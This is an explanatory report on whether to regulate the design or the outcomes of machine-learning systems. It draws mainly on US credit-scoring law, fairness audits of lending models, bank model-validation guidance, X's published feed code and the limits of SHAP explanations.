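# Regulating the design of AI algorithms rather than their outcomes

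## What it means to regulate design instead of outcomes

Regulating the design of an algorithm means setting legal requirements on how a company builds an automated system, rather than on what the system does in use. For example, a design requirement might bar a lender from using applicants' postcodes, while an outcome requirement might limit the gap between the approval rates of two ethnic groups. Governments and courts have tried one approach or the other with credit scores, hiring software, rents and aircraft components, and recently with the large general-purpose models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

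The choice is hardest for machine learning, in which a computer derives a decision procedure from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. Nobody writes down the whole design of such a system, so a legislator who wants to regulate design has to know which parts people choose.

### How a model is made

A bank that wants a model to decide on loan applications starts with data, such as the records of 100,000 past loans. For each loan, its staff keep some inputs (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict. The label might be whether the borrower defaulted within two years. Labelling the loans by profit instead would produce a different model. Labels often stand in for what people really care about. Parkes and Vohra (2019), in *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness*, a report on a workshop of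 computer scientists and economists, give the example of developers who want to predict crime but have to train on arrests, a poor and possibly biased substitute.

The staff then choose a form for the model and an objective, the quantity that training should make as large or as small as possible. One of the simplest forms multiplies each input x by a number w, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability of default:

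p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The numbers b, w₁, w₂ and so on are the model's weights. A common objective is to minimise the average penalty over past loans, where the penalty is −log p for a borrower who defaulted and −log(1 − p) for one who repaid. For a borrower who defaulted, the penalty is about 0.1 if the predicted probability of default was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

Training is the search for weights that make the average penalty small. The computer starts from arbitrary weights, calculates the penalty, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody at the bank picks the final values. Large neural networks learn in much the same way, but with billions of weights, and a single weight seldom means anything by itself. The search uses any statistical link in the data that helps prediction (a learned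 correlation), whether or not anyone intended it. If the inputs include the time of application, and people who applied at three in the morning defaulted more often, the model will use the time to predict defaults.

People make more choices after training. They set a threshold, for instance approving everyone whose predicted probability of default is below 10%. Lowering the threshold to 8% cuts approvals without changing the model's weights. They also decide whether a loan officer can overrule the score and when to retrain the model on newer loans. These choices matter because, as Parkes and Vohra point out, a model's output is only one input to a human decision, so the decision can be unfair even when the output is fair.

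People choose the data, labels, inputs, objective, form, threshold and deployment, and the computer learns the weights. The training pipeline is everything that produces the trained model, from data collection to later adjustments. A pipeline can produce a harmful model even when the people who built it meant well. The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, in Brookings' *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation*, discuss several notorious failures, including a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women". They find no malice or obvious negligence behind these failures. The engineers had followed the standard method of picking a narrow objective and searching for the model that does best on it.

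### Why source code is only part of the design

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, published the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026. By the account that X gives in the accompanying documentation, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, adds posts from elsewhere that resemble the user's past interests, and drops duplicates and posts by blocked authors. The rest go to a model named Phoenix, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots). For each post Phoenix estimates 15 probabilities, among them that the user will like it, reply to it, share it, or block its author. Ordinary code then combines them:

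score = Σ (coefficient of the action × probability of the action)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative coefficients. X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The remaining hand-written rules are the filters, the weighted sum and a step that lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly.

Anyone can therefore read the code and learn that a likely reply affects a post's score. But the code doesn't show which posts Phoenix predicts a particular person will reply to, because that depends on the model's weights, which depend on the training data. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, noted that the January release lacked the training data, the final model, and apparently the coefficients. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher there, considered the new code less transparent than it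 looked. Wiedemann said that readers could find political preferences in the code of earlier versions, but that these preferences are now in the trained model. That is one expert's opinion and not a measurement of the feed, but a trained model could contain a preference that the code doesn't show.

X has since released more, including a small pre-trained version of Phoenix in May 2026. The August release included the working coefficients, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report whose headline states that copying a post's link counts forty times as much as liking it. A regulator could read coefficients like these, question them or cap them. But platforms adjust such numbers frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed in discussing an earlier release. A formula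 can also do exactly what its designers specified and still give users something they don't want. In a Stanford-led study of X's feed, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the ranking treated outrage as a sign of interest.

### Three rules for the same loan model

Parkes and Vohra wrote of "input" and "output" regulation, and left open which works better and which part of the pipeline a regulator should address. This report uses the terms "design rule" and "outcome rule", with a "management-based rule" as the main alternative to both. For the bank's loan model, these rules might read as follows.

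- Design rule (a legal requirement on how a company builds a system): "The lender shall not use an applicant's postcode, or anything it derives from the postcode, in training or running the model."
- Outcome rule (a legal requirement on what a system does in use): "In every quarter, the approval rate of each ethnic group shall be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate."
- Management-based rule (a duty to run an internal process, with no prescribed design or result): "Before using the model, and every year after that, the lender shall test it for unequal treatment, document the findings and correct the problems it finds."

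The four-fifths figure comes from US guidelines on employment, which treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact.

The rules an inspector can enforce depend on her access to the system. Black-box access lets her only send the model applications and look at its decisions. White-box access lets her examine the model's weights and internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation, internal tests and conversations with staff. To check the postcode ban, she could submit the same application with two different postcodes and compare the scores. This would show whether the live model responds to postcodes, but not whether the bank used them to select the loans it trained on. To check that, she needs the training data and the code. She can check the approval-rate rule without access to the model if she has reliable records of who applied, which group they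 belonged to and what the bank decided. Outside-the-box access matters most for the yearly testing duty, because the evidence for it is almost entirely in documents.

### The case for design rules

The clearest advantage of regulating design is timing. A regulator can enforce an outcome rule only after the bank has made enough decisions to measure, and by then the bank has already turned people away. Kearns and Roth describe US technology regulation as a cycle of damage, fines and new guidelines. Their example is the $5 billion fine that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, imposed on Facebook for privacy violations. Newspapers discovered that the company had broken a 2011 agreement with the agency.

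Some outcomes are also very hard to count. Failures of aircraft software can be too rare for any practical test to reveal, and loan defaults take years to appear. When a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody ever learns of the mistake. Kearns and Roth claim that comparing error rates between groups takes only black-box experiments and a few averages. That holds where the right answers are on record, as when courts can see who reoffended, but not for applicants a lender has refused. Parkes and Vohra mention a remedy: approve a random selection of applicants with insufficient scores and see who repays. The lender would have to bear the losses.

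Even a countable outcome needs a definition, and reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose 80% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60% in another, and a bank's model predicts perfectly who will repay. The bank approves exactly those applicants, so its error rate is zero in both groups. But the ratio of approval rates is 60/80, or 0.75, which breaks the four-fifths rule. To comply, the bank must refuse some applicants who would repay or lend to some who would not. A legislator may still want the rule, for instance because the difference in repayment has unjust causes, but has to choose between equal error rates and similar approval rates, and cannot settle that choice by measurement.

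Some design requirements carry a mathematical guarantee that output tests can't easily match. Differential privacy, the main example in the Brookings report, is a method for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. To release an average salary, a program calculates the average and adds a random number to it. If this is done correctly, an outsider can't do much better than guess whether a given person's data was included, whatever else she knows. An inspector could not confirm this from the published figure and would have to examine how the program generates the random number.

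AI agents are systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking their own steps. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study with funding from Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that supervision after the fact can't manage risk when software makes decisions and carries them out without human approval. If they are right, more of the risk has to be managed before deployment.

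### The case against design rules

The same study also contains an argument against design rules. Reed and colleagues write that regulation is based on the assumption that the firm it addresses knows the risks of its activity and can control them. With AI, the developer often knows a model's weaknesses without knowing how it will eventually be used, while the business using it may not know those weaknesses. Some risks arise only when several companies' components are combined. A design rule addressed to any one company may therefore require something that company cannot do.

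Regulators know even less. Coglianese (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning*, argues against detailed design rules because algorithms vary so much. They differ in type, data and use, companies constantly combine and update them, and one model may serve two different purposes inside the same firm. A uniform prescriptive standard would require the regulator to tell companies exactly how to design, train and use their models, and Coglianese thinks agencies will "almost surely never" have the capacity to do that. Such a standard also risks locking in the technology that existed when it was written, since legislatures can't revise rules as quickly as companies update algorithms. When X published its feed code in January 2026, its owner Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

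Probably the most serious objection to regulating design is that nobody may know how a given design choice affects the outcome. The postcode ban may not work as intended, because other inputs can carry the same information. Part of the cause of an outcome may also lie outside the system. Kearns and Roth cite a study in which Google showed advertisements for science and technology jobs to men more often than to women, at least partly because advertisers were willing to pay more for women's clicks. An inspector could have reviewed all of Google's code without finding that cause.

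Coglianese prefers management-based rules to outcome rules. Outcome rules work where someone can define the result clearly and monitor it, and terms such as "fair" and "explainable" are far from meeting those conditions. Management-based rules need neither an agreed measure of success nor an engineer's knowledge of the model. Studies in other fields suggest that such rules can reduce risks, though the evidence on long-term effects is weaker. Coglianese also warns that the required assessments can become rote paperwork. A bank, for example, could test its loan model every year, file the report and change very little.

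Kearns and Roth are more hopeful about measurement. They want regulators to first define precisely the behaviour that algorithms should avoid, so that engineers can design for it and agencies can audit for it continuously, through confidential access to companies' systems. They concede that most agencies lack the staff to do this. Their approach combines regulation of design and outcomes, and it depends on quantifiable goals.

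Almada (2023), in *Regulating Machine Learning by Design*, argues that it makes sense to build a legal requirement into software only when people accept the requirement as legitimate, a programmer can express it in "if–then" terms, and the company can change it later. Machine learning seldom meets these conditions, partly because its outputs are statistical, so a small change in the law may require extensive rework. Firms that must comply anyway may pursue only the parts of the law's purpose that they can write into a specification. Almada still sees a place for well-defined duties, such as the requirement in the draft EU AI Act that high-risk systems automatically log events while they run.

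A design rule can be judged by whether a legislator can state it precisely, whether an inspector, with the access she will actually have, can check compliance, and whether compliance produces the result the legislator wanted. The logging duty does well on all three, largely because the legislator wanted the log itself. The postcode ban is precise, and an inspector with the code and training data can check it, but a bank could comply fully and still approve and refuse almost the same people.

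## US credit scoring: rules on inputs, reasons and validation

American law has rules similar to the imaginary bank's postcode ban. In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Federal Reserve wrote the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took them over in 2011. Some lenders were already using statistical scoring systems in the 1970s, so Regulation B contains some of the oldest law on how to build one.

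### What Regulation B requires of a scoring system

The simplest requirement is that a lender leave an applicant's race, sex and religion out of its scoring model, because it may not use them to decide on a loan. An inspector can check this from a list of the model's inputs. As Gillis (2022) points out in *The Input Fallacy*, checking is easier with a model than with a loan officer, who has seen the applicant and can't prove that what they saw made no difference.

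Age is a partial exception. A lender may use it in a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as applicants aged 62 or over don't lose points for their age. For a system to qualify, the lender must build it to judge creditworthiness, using a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The lender must also validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it from time to time. These conditions cover the system's data, objective, method and maintenance, but don't set a minimum accuracy.

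The Federal Reserve wrote these rules with scorecards in mind. A scorecard is a table that gives an applicant, say, 20 points for owning a home and 15 for five years in the same job, so an inspector can look up the points for being over 62. A machine learning model has no such table. Age might raise one 65-year-old's score and lower another's, depending on the rest of their applications. Even in a simple formula, the weight on age can be misleading, because older people tend to have longer credit histories and training can move weight from one input to the other with little change in the predictions. Gillis doubts that a lender using machine learning could ever show that it treats older applicants at least as well as younger ones, and concludes that such lenders probably can't use age at all.

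Regulation B also entitles a refused applicant to the lender's specific, principal reasons, and it isn't enough to tell her that her score was too low. A lender that uses a scorecard can see where she lost the most points, but one that uses a complex model has to estimate the reasons, by methods that the next section describes. The duty helps applicants correct errors in their files, but it also restricts design, because a lender can't lawfully use a model if it can't give reasons for refusals based on it.

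### The effects test and its removal

From 1977, Regulation B also had a rule about results, in a note that Congress had intended an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about employment. Under this test, a practice could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. A plaintiff or regulator first had to identify a practice that disadvantaged a protected group. The lender could defend it by showing that it met a legitimate business need, but the defence failed if a less discriminatory practice would have met the need equally well. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and intentional discrimination disparate treatment.

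Suppose a bank offers overdrafts only to people above a certain income. If women earn less on average, they will fail this condition more often. The bank could keep the condition by showing that people with lower incomes are less likely to repay an overdraft of the same size. According to the summary of case law in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), courts have accepted creditworthiness as the only business objective that justifies unequal lending. Courts have rejected arguments from "market forces", such as a group's greater willingness to pay.

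The effects test was therefore a different kind of outcome rule from the four-fifths rule. It had no fixed limit, and a gap between groups was only the first step in a case. Gillis argues that the rest of the analysis was mostly about inputs, particularly which ones caused the gap and whether the lender had a good reason to use them. These questions are hard to answer for machine-learning models. A model may use the brand of an applicant's phone because it predicts default, even though buying a new phone doesn't make anyone a safer borrower. And if any improvement in prediction counts as a business need, lenders can justify almost every input that remains after training.

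A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the effects test from Regulation B. The CFPB relied mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race and other protected characteristics. When the Supreme Court read the employment and housing statutes to cover disparate impact, it relied on phrases about the effects of a practice, and the credit statute has no such phrases. The Trump administration made a separate policy argument in an April 2025 executive order. It said that the threat of liability for unequal results pushes businesses to take race into account, which discrimination law should prevent.

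Critics answer that Congress intended the effects test to apply. Committee reports from the 1970s endorsed the test, and regulators applied it for decades under presidents of both parties. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) add in *The Fair Lending Model* that the new rule doesn't settle whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does. Since 2024, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the CFPB's view doesn't bind them. But many of the earlier decisions relied partly on a regulation that endorsed the test, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question for credit, so the outcome is uncertain.

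Other laws still apply. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. Some states have their own rules, such as the regulations New Jersey adopted in December 2025, which spell out disparate-impact liability, including for lenders. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over an underwriting model whose inputs included the average default rate at the applicant's college. The attorney general said this input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also agreed to set up fair lending tests and controls.

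For most consumer loans, though, the remaining parts of Regulation B are mainly design rules, so it matters a great deal how much barring an input changes the result.

### Removing race and its proxies from a mortgage model

Gillis studied this by simulating a mortgage lender with data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which had collected 1990 mortgage applications and surveyed lenders for more details about the applicants' finances, jobs and properties. The dataset is old but unusually detailed, with more than 40 variables, and it records race, sex, age and marital status.

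The loan data doesn't record who repaid, so Gillis simulated defaults by fitting a model of which applications the lenders had rejected and scaling its output to match published default rates. The simulation therefore can't show how often any group really defaults. If loan officers in 1990 were biased, the simulated defaults probably contain their bias too. The simulation can still show how removing inputs changes a model's behavior.

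The imaginary lender trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers and applied it to 2,000 others. (An appendix puts the whole dataset at around 3,000, so these numbers can't all be exact.) Although race was not an input, the median predicted risk was higher for minority applicants than for white applicants. The lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, so minority applicants would have paid more.

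Gillis then removed the ten variables that correlated most strongly with race. The gap between the medians narrowed but didn't close. Part of the narrowing was unrelated to race, because a model with fewer inputs has less information to distinguish people, so its predictions for everyone are closer together. The article shows the gap only in graphs, so it is hard to tell how much the exclusion reduced it.

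The gap persisted because the remaining variables, in combination, still carried information about race. To show how common this is, Gillis tried to predict other protected characteristics from the rest of the data. Gillis measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The model scored 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.9 for marital status. The inputs were mostly traditional mortgage variables, so a lender with shopping histories or phone data could presumably predict these characteristics more accurately.

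Gillis predicted whether a borrower was Black, first from the census equivalent of postcodes and then from the ordinary mortgage variables. According to the article, the mortgage variables did better at almost every cut-off. The text gives the higher AUC (0.86 against 0.79) to the postcodes, but this contradicts its description of the curves and is probably a slip. If so, a legislator who bans postcodes because they reveal race still leaves lenders with variables that together predict it better.

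This doesn't show that the lender's model was using race. Even when a model could infer an applicant's age from other data, doing so may not improve its predictions. Gillis accepts this for characteristics that predict default only because they stand in for something else, such as wealth. Race, for example, adds little once the model has good data on wealth. The worry is greater when the characteristic itself affects repayment, as age may, because an older borrower is more likely to die before repaying. In that case, better data only makes it easier for training to find a substitute for the barred input.

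A stricter design rule would allow only inputs on an approved list. In the simulation, a model restricted to a few traditional variables predicted default less accurately than one with the full set. The loss would be greater for people without a credit score. In 2010 about 11% of American adults had no credit record and another 8.3% had one too thin or too old to score, and Black and Hispanic people were more likely to be in these groups. Some people without a score could show that they always paid their rent on time, but a lender limited to traditional inputs could not take that into account.

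Barring lenders from using race can widen the gap in predicted risk between groups. In a separate hypothetical example by Gillis, ability is equally common in all groups and able people default less. The lender can't observe ability, only whether someone went to college, and colleges discriminate against minority applicants. A model without race treats not having gone to college as the same bad sign for everyone, while a model that includes race can learn that it is a weaker sign of risk for minority applicants. This brings the two groups' predicted risks closer together. The result depends on the example's assumptions, and Gillis doesn't claim that including race always helps, only that nobody can tell in advance which way the effect will go.

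### An audit of 79,251 real loans

Unlike the simulation, the study by Coots and colleagues used real repayments. A large US online lending platform gave them data on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including every input to its underwriting model. The platform approved and priced loans automatically, without using race or gender. The researchers used estimates of race based on surnames and addresses, and of gender based on first names, because the law generally bars lenders from asking applicants for non-mortgage loans about either.

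The auditors' test comes from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices every loan correctly for its risk, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. If one group's loans earn more, the lender has probably overcharged that group relative to its risk. The auditors measured profit by the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments, discounted to the date of the loan, equal what the lender paid out.

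| Borrowers | Annual return to the lender |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

So Black borrowers and men received relatively good terms for their risk, and women relatively bad ones. The auditors checked two other explanations. The lender did want higher returns on riskier loans, but it had set some of its highest target returns for Black borrowers and men, so their loans should have earned more than average. The gaps in returns also remained when the auditors tested whether Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. For this test, they used a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate the returns if everyone the platform approved had accepted the loan they first asked for.

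The most likely cause is miscalibration. A model is calibrated for a group if, for example, about 10% of the members it rates at a 10% risk of default go on to default. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the auditors trained a substitute on the same inputs, again without race or gender. The substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. This evidence about the platform's model is indirect, but the platform's prices support it. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

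Leaving out race or gender can be enough to make a credit model's predictions inaccurate for a group. Suppose 1,000 borrowers are identical on every permitted input, but 900 belong to a group in which 10% default and 100 to a group in which 20% do, perhaps because they have fewer relatives who could help them through a bad month. A model without data on group membership will predict the average default rate, 11%, for everyone. That is one point too high for the larger group and nine points too low for the smaller one.

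When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to their model, its estimates matched the observed default rates for every group. They calculated that a lender using the corrected model would lower its approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points, charge Black borrowers 0.8 points more interest, and raise its approval rate for women by 1.5 points. The correction is illegal because it uses barred inputs, and a legislator who barred them to help Black borrowers might not want it anyway.

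The audit covers one lender, and the loans ran through the pandemic, which no underwriting model from 2019 could have predicted. Other researchers have found similar errors in credit scores, though, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to this platform. Together, the audit and the simulation are fairly strong evidence that a ban on using race or gender doesn't determine how a model will treat borrowers of a given race or gender. Minority borrowers in the simulation did worse under a model without race, but Black borrowers in the audit did better, relative to their risk, than they would have under a model that included it.

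### Testing prices before anyone pays them

Gillis concludes that regulators should look at outcomes instead, and proposes a way to do so before a lender makes any loans. The lender chooses its inputs and algorithm freely. The regulator then applies the finished pricing rule to a dataset of hypothetical borrowers to see what each would pay, and decides whether the differences between groups amount to discrimination. It can keep the dataset secret so that the lender can't tune its model to the test. This largely answers the complaint that outcome rules work only after the harm is done. The regulator needs only black-box access to the pricing rule.

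The difficult part of the test is deciding whether a lender passes. One option is to ask whether borrowers in similar situations pay the same, but the regulator then has to list the differences that may justify a different price. No lender can fail if the list includes everything that predicts default, while many would fail if it leaves out credit scores. Gillis says that choosing what to list is a question of values, not statistics, and argues that the test at least forces the regulator to answer it openly.

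Regulators could also ask whether a new model makes gaps larger or smaller than the method it replaces. The CFPB did something like this with Upstart, a company that uses education and other unusual data to assess borrowers. In 2017 the agency gave Upstart a "no-action letter", a promise of some protection from enforcement, and Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, at average interest rates 16% lower. These are the company's own results, and a comparison with past practice is a weak test where past practice was bad. Gillis suggests making the test stricter over time.

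The test is also hard to run in practice, because the regulator's hypothetical borrowers need values for every input the model uses. Online lenders' models may use thousands of inputs, many of them proprietary, and no public dataset contains them. Gillis mentions that lenders could run the test themselves and report the results, but then the regulator would have to trust the lenders' data.

Becker's profit test avoids this, because it needs only the borrowers' demographics and the payments on each loan. But the payments on a three-year loan take three years to arrive. The test also cannot detect unfair refusals. A lender could turn away minority applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly and still pass the test.

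The two approaches can also give opposite results for the same lender. The platform in the audit rated Black borrowers as riskier than average, so comparing raw interest rates would probably have suggested that it was treating them badly, while the profit test suggested the opposite.

### Model validation in banks

Banks also have reason to examine their models because a bad one can lose them a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on this risk. It was mostly a management-based rule, about how banks should develop, check and control their models.

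Under SR 11-7, a bank was to document each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, what it assumes and where it may fail. Reviewers were to judge its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design suits the purpose. For the loan model in the previous section, they might ask why the staff chose default within two years as the label, or whether a model trained on loans from a boom can predict defaults well in a recession. The reviewers were to be independent, with no part in building the model and no stake in its approval, but with enough expertise and authority to challenge its developers. After approval, the bank was to keep comparing the model's predictions with actual results.

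This is much closer to an inspection of the whole training pipeline than anything in Regulation B. But its purpose is to protect the bank, and a model can be good for the bank even if its predictions are wrong for a particular group. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, adding race and gender corrected the errors for Black borrowers and women but raised the model's AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, which is within the margin of error. A reviewer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to object to the original model.

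In April 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the general idea of managing model risk but is explicitly non-binding, focuses on banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes agentic AI and generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). SR 11-7 was also guidance rather than law, but banks treated it as nearly compulsory because examiners judged them by it. How much changes will depend on what examiners do when a bank ignores SR 26-2.

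The guidance covers an ordinary model that predicts default, but not a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and summarises them for a loan officer, although the language model might affect the decision just as much. Regulation B still applies to the decision, whatever technology the lender uses. But the exclusion removes the main federal description of how banks should validate such systems, at a time when banks have the least experience with them.

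### How lenders screen variables and search for alternatives

Little of this shows what lenders do in practice, and they rarely talk about it. The best evidence of these rules in daily use comes from Black and colleagues, who interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations about how lenders test their models for discrimination. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test. They don't represent the whole industry, since nobody from a small lender or a state regulator took part. The people interviewed may also have described their own work too favourably.

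Every interviewee at a lender subject to the fair lending laws described a compliance team. The team usually starts with the inputs, asking whether each variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness and then calculating whether any correlates too closely with a protected characteristic. A former regulator described lenders sorting variables into red, yellow and green lists. They keep red variables out of their models, look further into yellow ones, and use green ones freely because these have a clear and defensible connection with credit. In effect, many lenders have adopted their own design rule of the kind that Gillis criticises, and it restricts inputs well beyond those that Regulation B bars by name.

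Many lenders also measure the results of their most important models, such as those that approve or price loans. They typically estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approval rates or average scores between groups. If the gap is large, they look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts about as well but with a smaller gap. Such models can exist because many combinations of inputs and settings often give nearly the same accuracy, and ordinary training does not favour the fairest one.

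Most interviewees said their firms search by a method called drop-one. Staff remove one input, retrain the model, check the gap, put the input back and try the next. This takes little effort and is easy to explain to an examiner. It is also weak because, as in the mortgage simulation, if ten variables together carry the information about race, removing any one of them changes little. Several engineers told Black and colleagues that drop-one no longer works for complex models.

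A few firms go much further and train thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, then pick the one with the smallest gap among those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. This usefully combines the two kinds of regulation. The lender measures an outcome and changes the design in response, so nobody has to know in advance which design choice causes the gap.

Searching for a fairer model achieves little if the firm won't accept any loss of accuracy, and some firms allowed none. One interviewee described modellers whose model scored 0.5 on a standard measure of how well it separates good borrowers from bad, and who would reject a fairer alternative that scored 0.49. The interviewee thought this inconsistent, because firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% with age before retraining it. Business managers usually make the final decision, and they can overrule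 the fair lending team and accept the legal risk.

The ban on using race also hinders the search. Many firms worry that a modeller who sees data on applicants' race while building a model might be committing disparate treatment, so they keep the data with a separate team. An engineer said that when a model failed the test, the modellers were told to change it but weren't allowed to see the analysis, so they didn't know what to change. Another firm gave its modellers an automatic tool for estimating bias but limited how often they could run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographics indirectly. Black and colleagues think the legal risk is smaller than firms believe, but the belief still leads firms to choose weaker methods.

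### Why examinations mattered

Lenders searched for alternatives and documented the searches mainly because of inspections. The federal agency that enforces US employment law mostly waits for complaints, but financial regulators can routinely send examiners into a bank to look at its models, documents and tests, even if they don't suspect wrongdoing. A lawyer at one lender said the firm worried more about examiners than about lawsuits, because "we go through fair lending exams all the time". The lawyer said it did the searches and documentation mostly to avoid an unpleasant examination.

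This makes sense because it is hard for an applicant to discover discrimination by a model. A refused applicant doesn't see the other applicants, the rejected variables or any fairer model that managers decided not to use. An examiner with outside-the-box access can ask for all of these. In insurance, by contrast, one interviewee saw no regular testing and thought companies would do it only if they had to. Another pointed out that testing without a legal duty can even be risky, since it creates evidence that a plaintiff might use.

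But examiners seldom told lenders exactly what to do. There was no official threshold for an acceptable gap or loss of accuracy, and one engineer had hardly seen two institutions do the search the same way. This freedom let some firms try better methods, while others did as little as they could defend. A lawyer at one lender said it often didn't test models built on ordinary credit data, because it expected to be able to justify them. Much of the work was writing memos to explain why a gap was acceptable, the rote paperwork that Coglianese warned about. The interviews can't show how far gaps between groups fell, because Black and colleagues didn't measure them.

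A system that depends on examiners can also change without a change in the law. Before it amended Regulation B, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". According to Black and colleagues, this essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact. Lenders can continue the searches voluntarily, and those that offer mortgages or have customers in states such as New Jersey still have legal reasons to. But the lawyer whose firm was examined all the time said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

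## What an explanation of a complex model can tell a regulator

A lender that uses a complex model has to estimate why the model refused an applicant, and a regulator has to make a similar estimate to judge whether a model relies on an input it shouldn't use. Some of this difficulty arises even in a simple model with two inputs.

### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a bank gives each applicant a stability score based on two numbers. The first, x₁, is how many years she says she has been in her job. The second, x₂, is how many years her salary has been arriving in her bank account. In the bank's records of past loans, the two numbers are always equal. The bank could use any model of the form

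f(x) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

Someone with 10 years on both counts scores 10, whatever the value of a. All these models make the same predictions on the past loans, so they are equally accurate on them. But if a is 1, the model uses only what the applicant says, and if a is 0, it uses only the salary payments. If a is 2, the model subtracts the years of salary payments.

Now someone applies who has been in her job for 10 years but changed banks a year ago. Her score is 10 if a is 1, 1 if a is 0, and 19 if a is 2. More past loans of the same kind wouldn't help the bank choose between these models, because every borrower would have spent as many years in their job as with their bank.

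Training still produces one model. Because the inputs are equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. If the weights start at 0.6 and 0.2 and the best fit requires them to add up to 1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. The apparent importance of each input therefore depends on the arbitrary starting weights.

An inspector can look up the value of a if she has white-box access, or work it out with black-box access by submitting an application in which the two numbers differ. Either way, she can find out how the model treats the unusual applicants whose numbers differ. For everyone else, the data don't determine which of the two correlations we should say the model relies on. If the law barred lenders from using salary payments, the bank could set a to 1, and every applicant whose numbers match would get the same score as before.

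Inputs in real data often partly overlap, so many different models can come close to the best possible accuracy. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls these models the "Rashomon set" of a dataset. Rudin suspects that such sets are often large, because very different algorithms tend to perform about equally well on the same data.

### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

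Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the responsibility for a prediction. The most common method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. In a model with p inputs, the share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from a baseline, usually the training data. This is equivalent to setting the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, measuring how much the average prediction changes when j is set, and averaging that change over every possible order.

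Take the model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the applicant with 10 years in her job and 1 year of salary payments. The average past borrower has 4 years of each.

- With nothing revealed, the prediction is 4.
- With only x₁ revealed, it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.
- With only x₂ revealed, it is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1.
- With both revealed, it is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3.

With two inputs there are two orders, so each counts for half:

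φ₁ = ½ (8.2 − 4) + ½ (7.3 − 3.1) = 4.2

φ₂ = ½ (3.1 − 4) + ½ (7.3 − 8.2) = −0.9

The shares add up to 3.3, which is the difference between her score and the average. If the bank refused her, it could cite her short history of salary payments as the reason, because that input lowered her score.

Shares are harder to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk only for applicants with both large debts and a short time in their job, and the baseline applicant has neither. Each input gets a share of 5 points, although fixing either problem would remove all 10.

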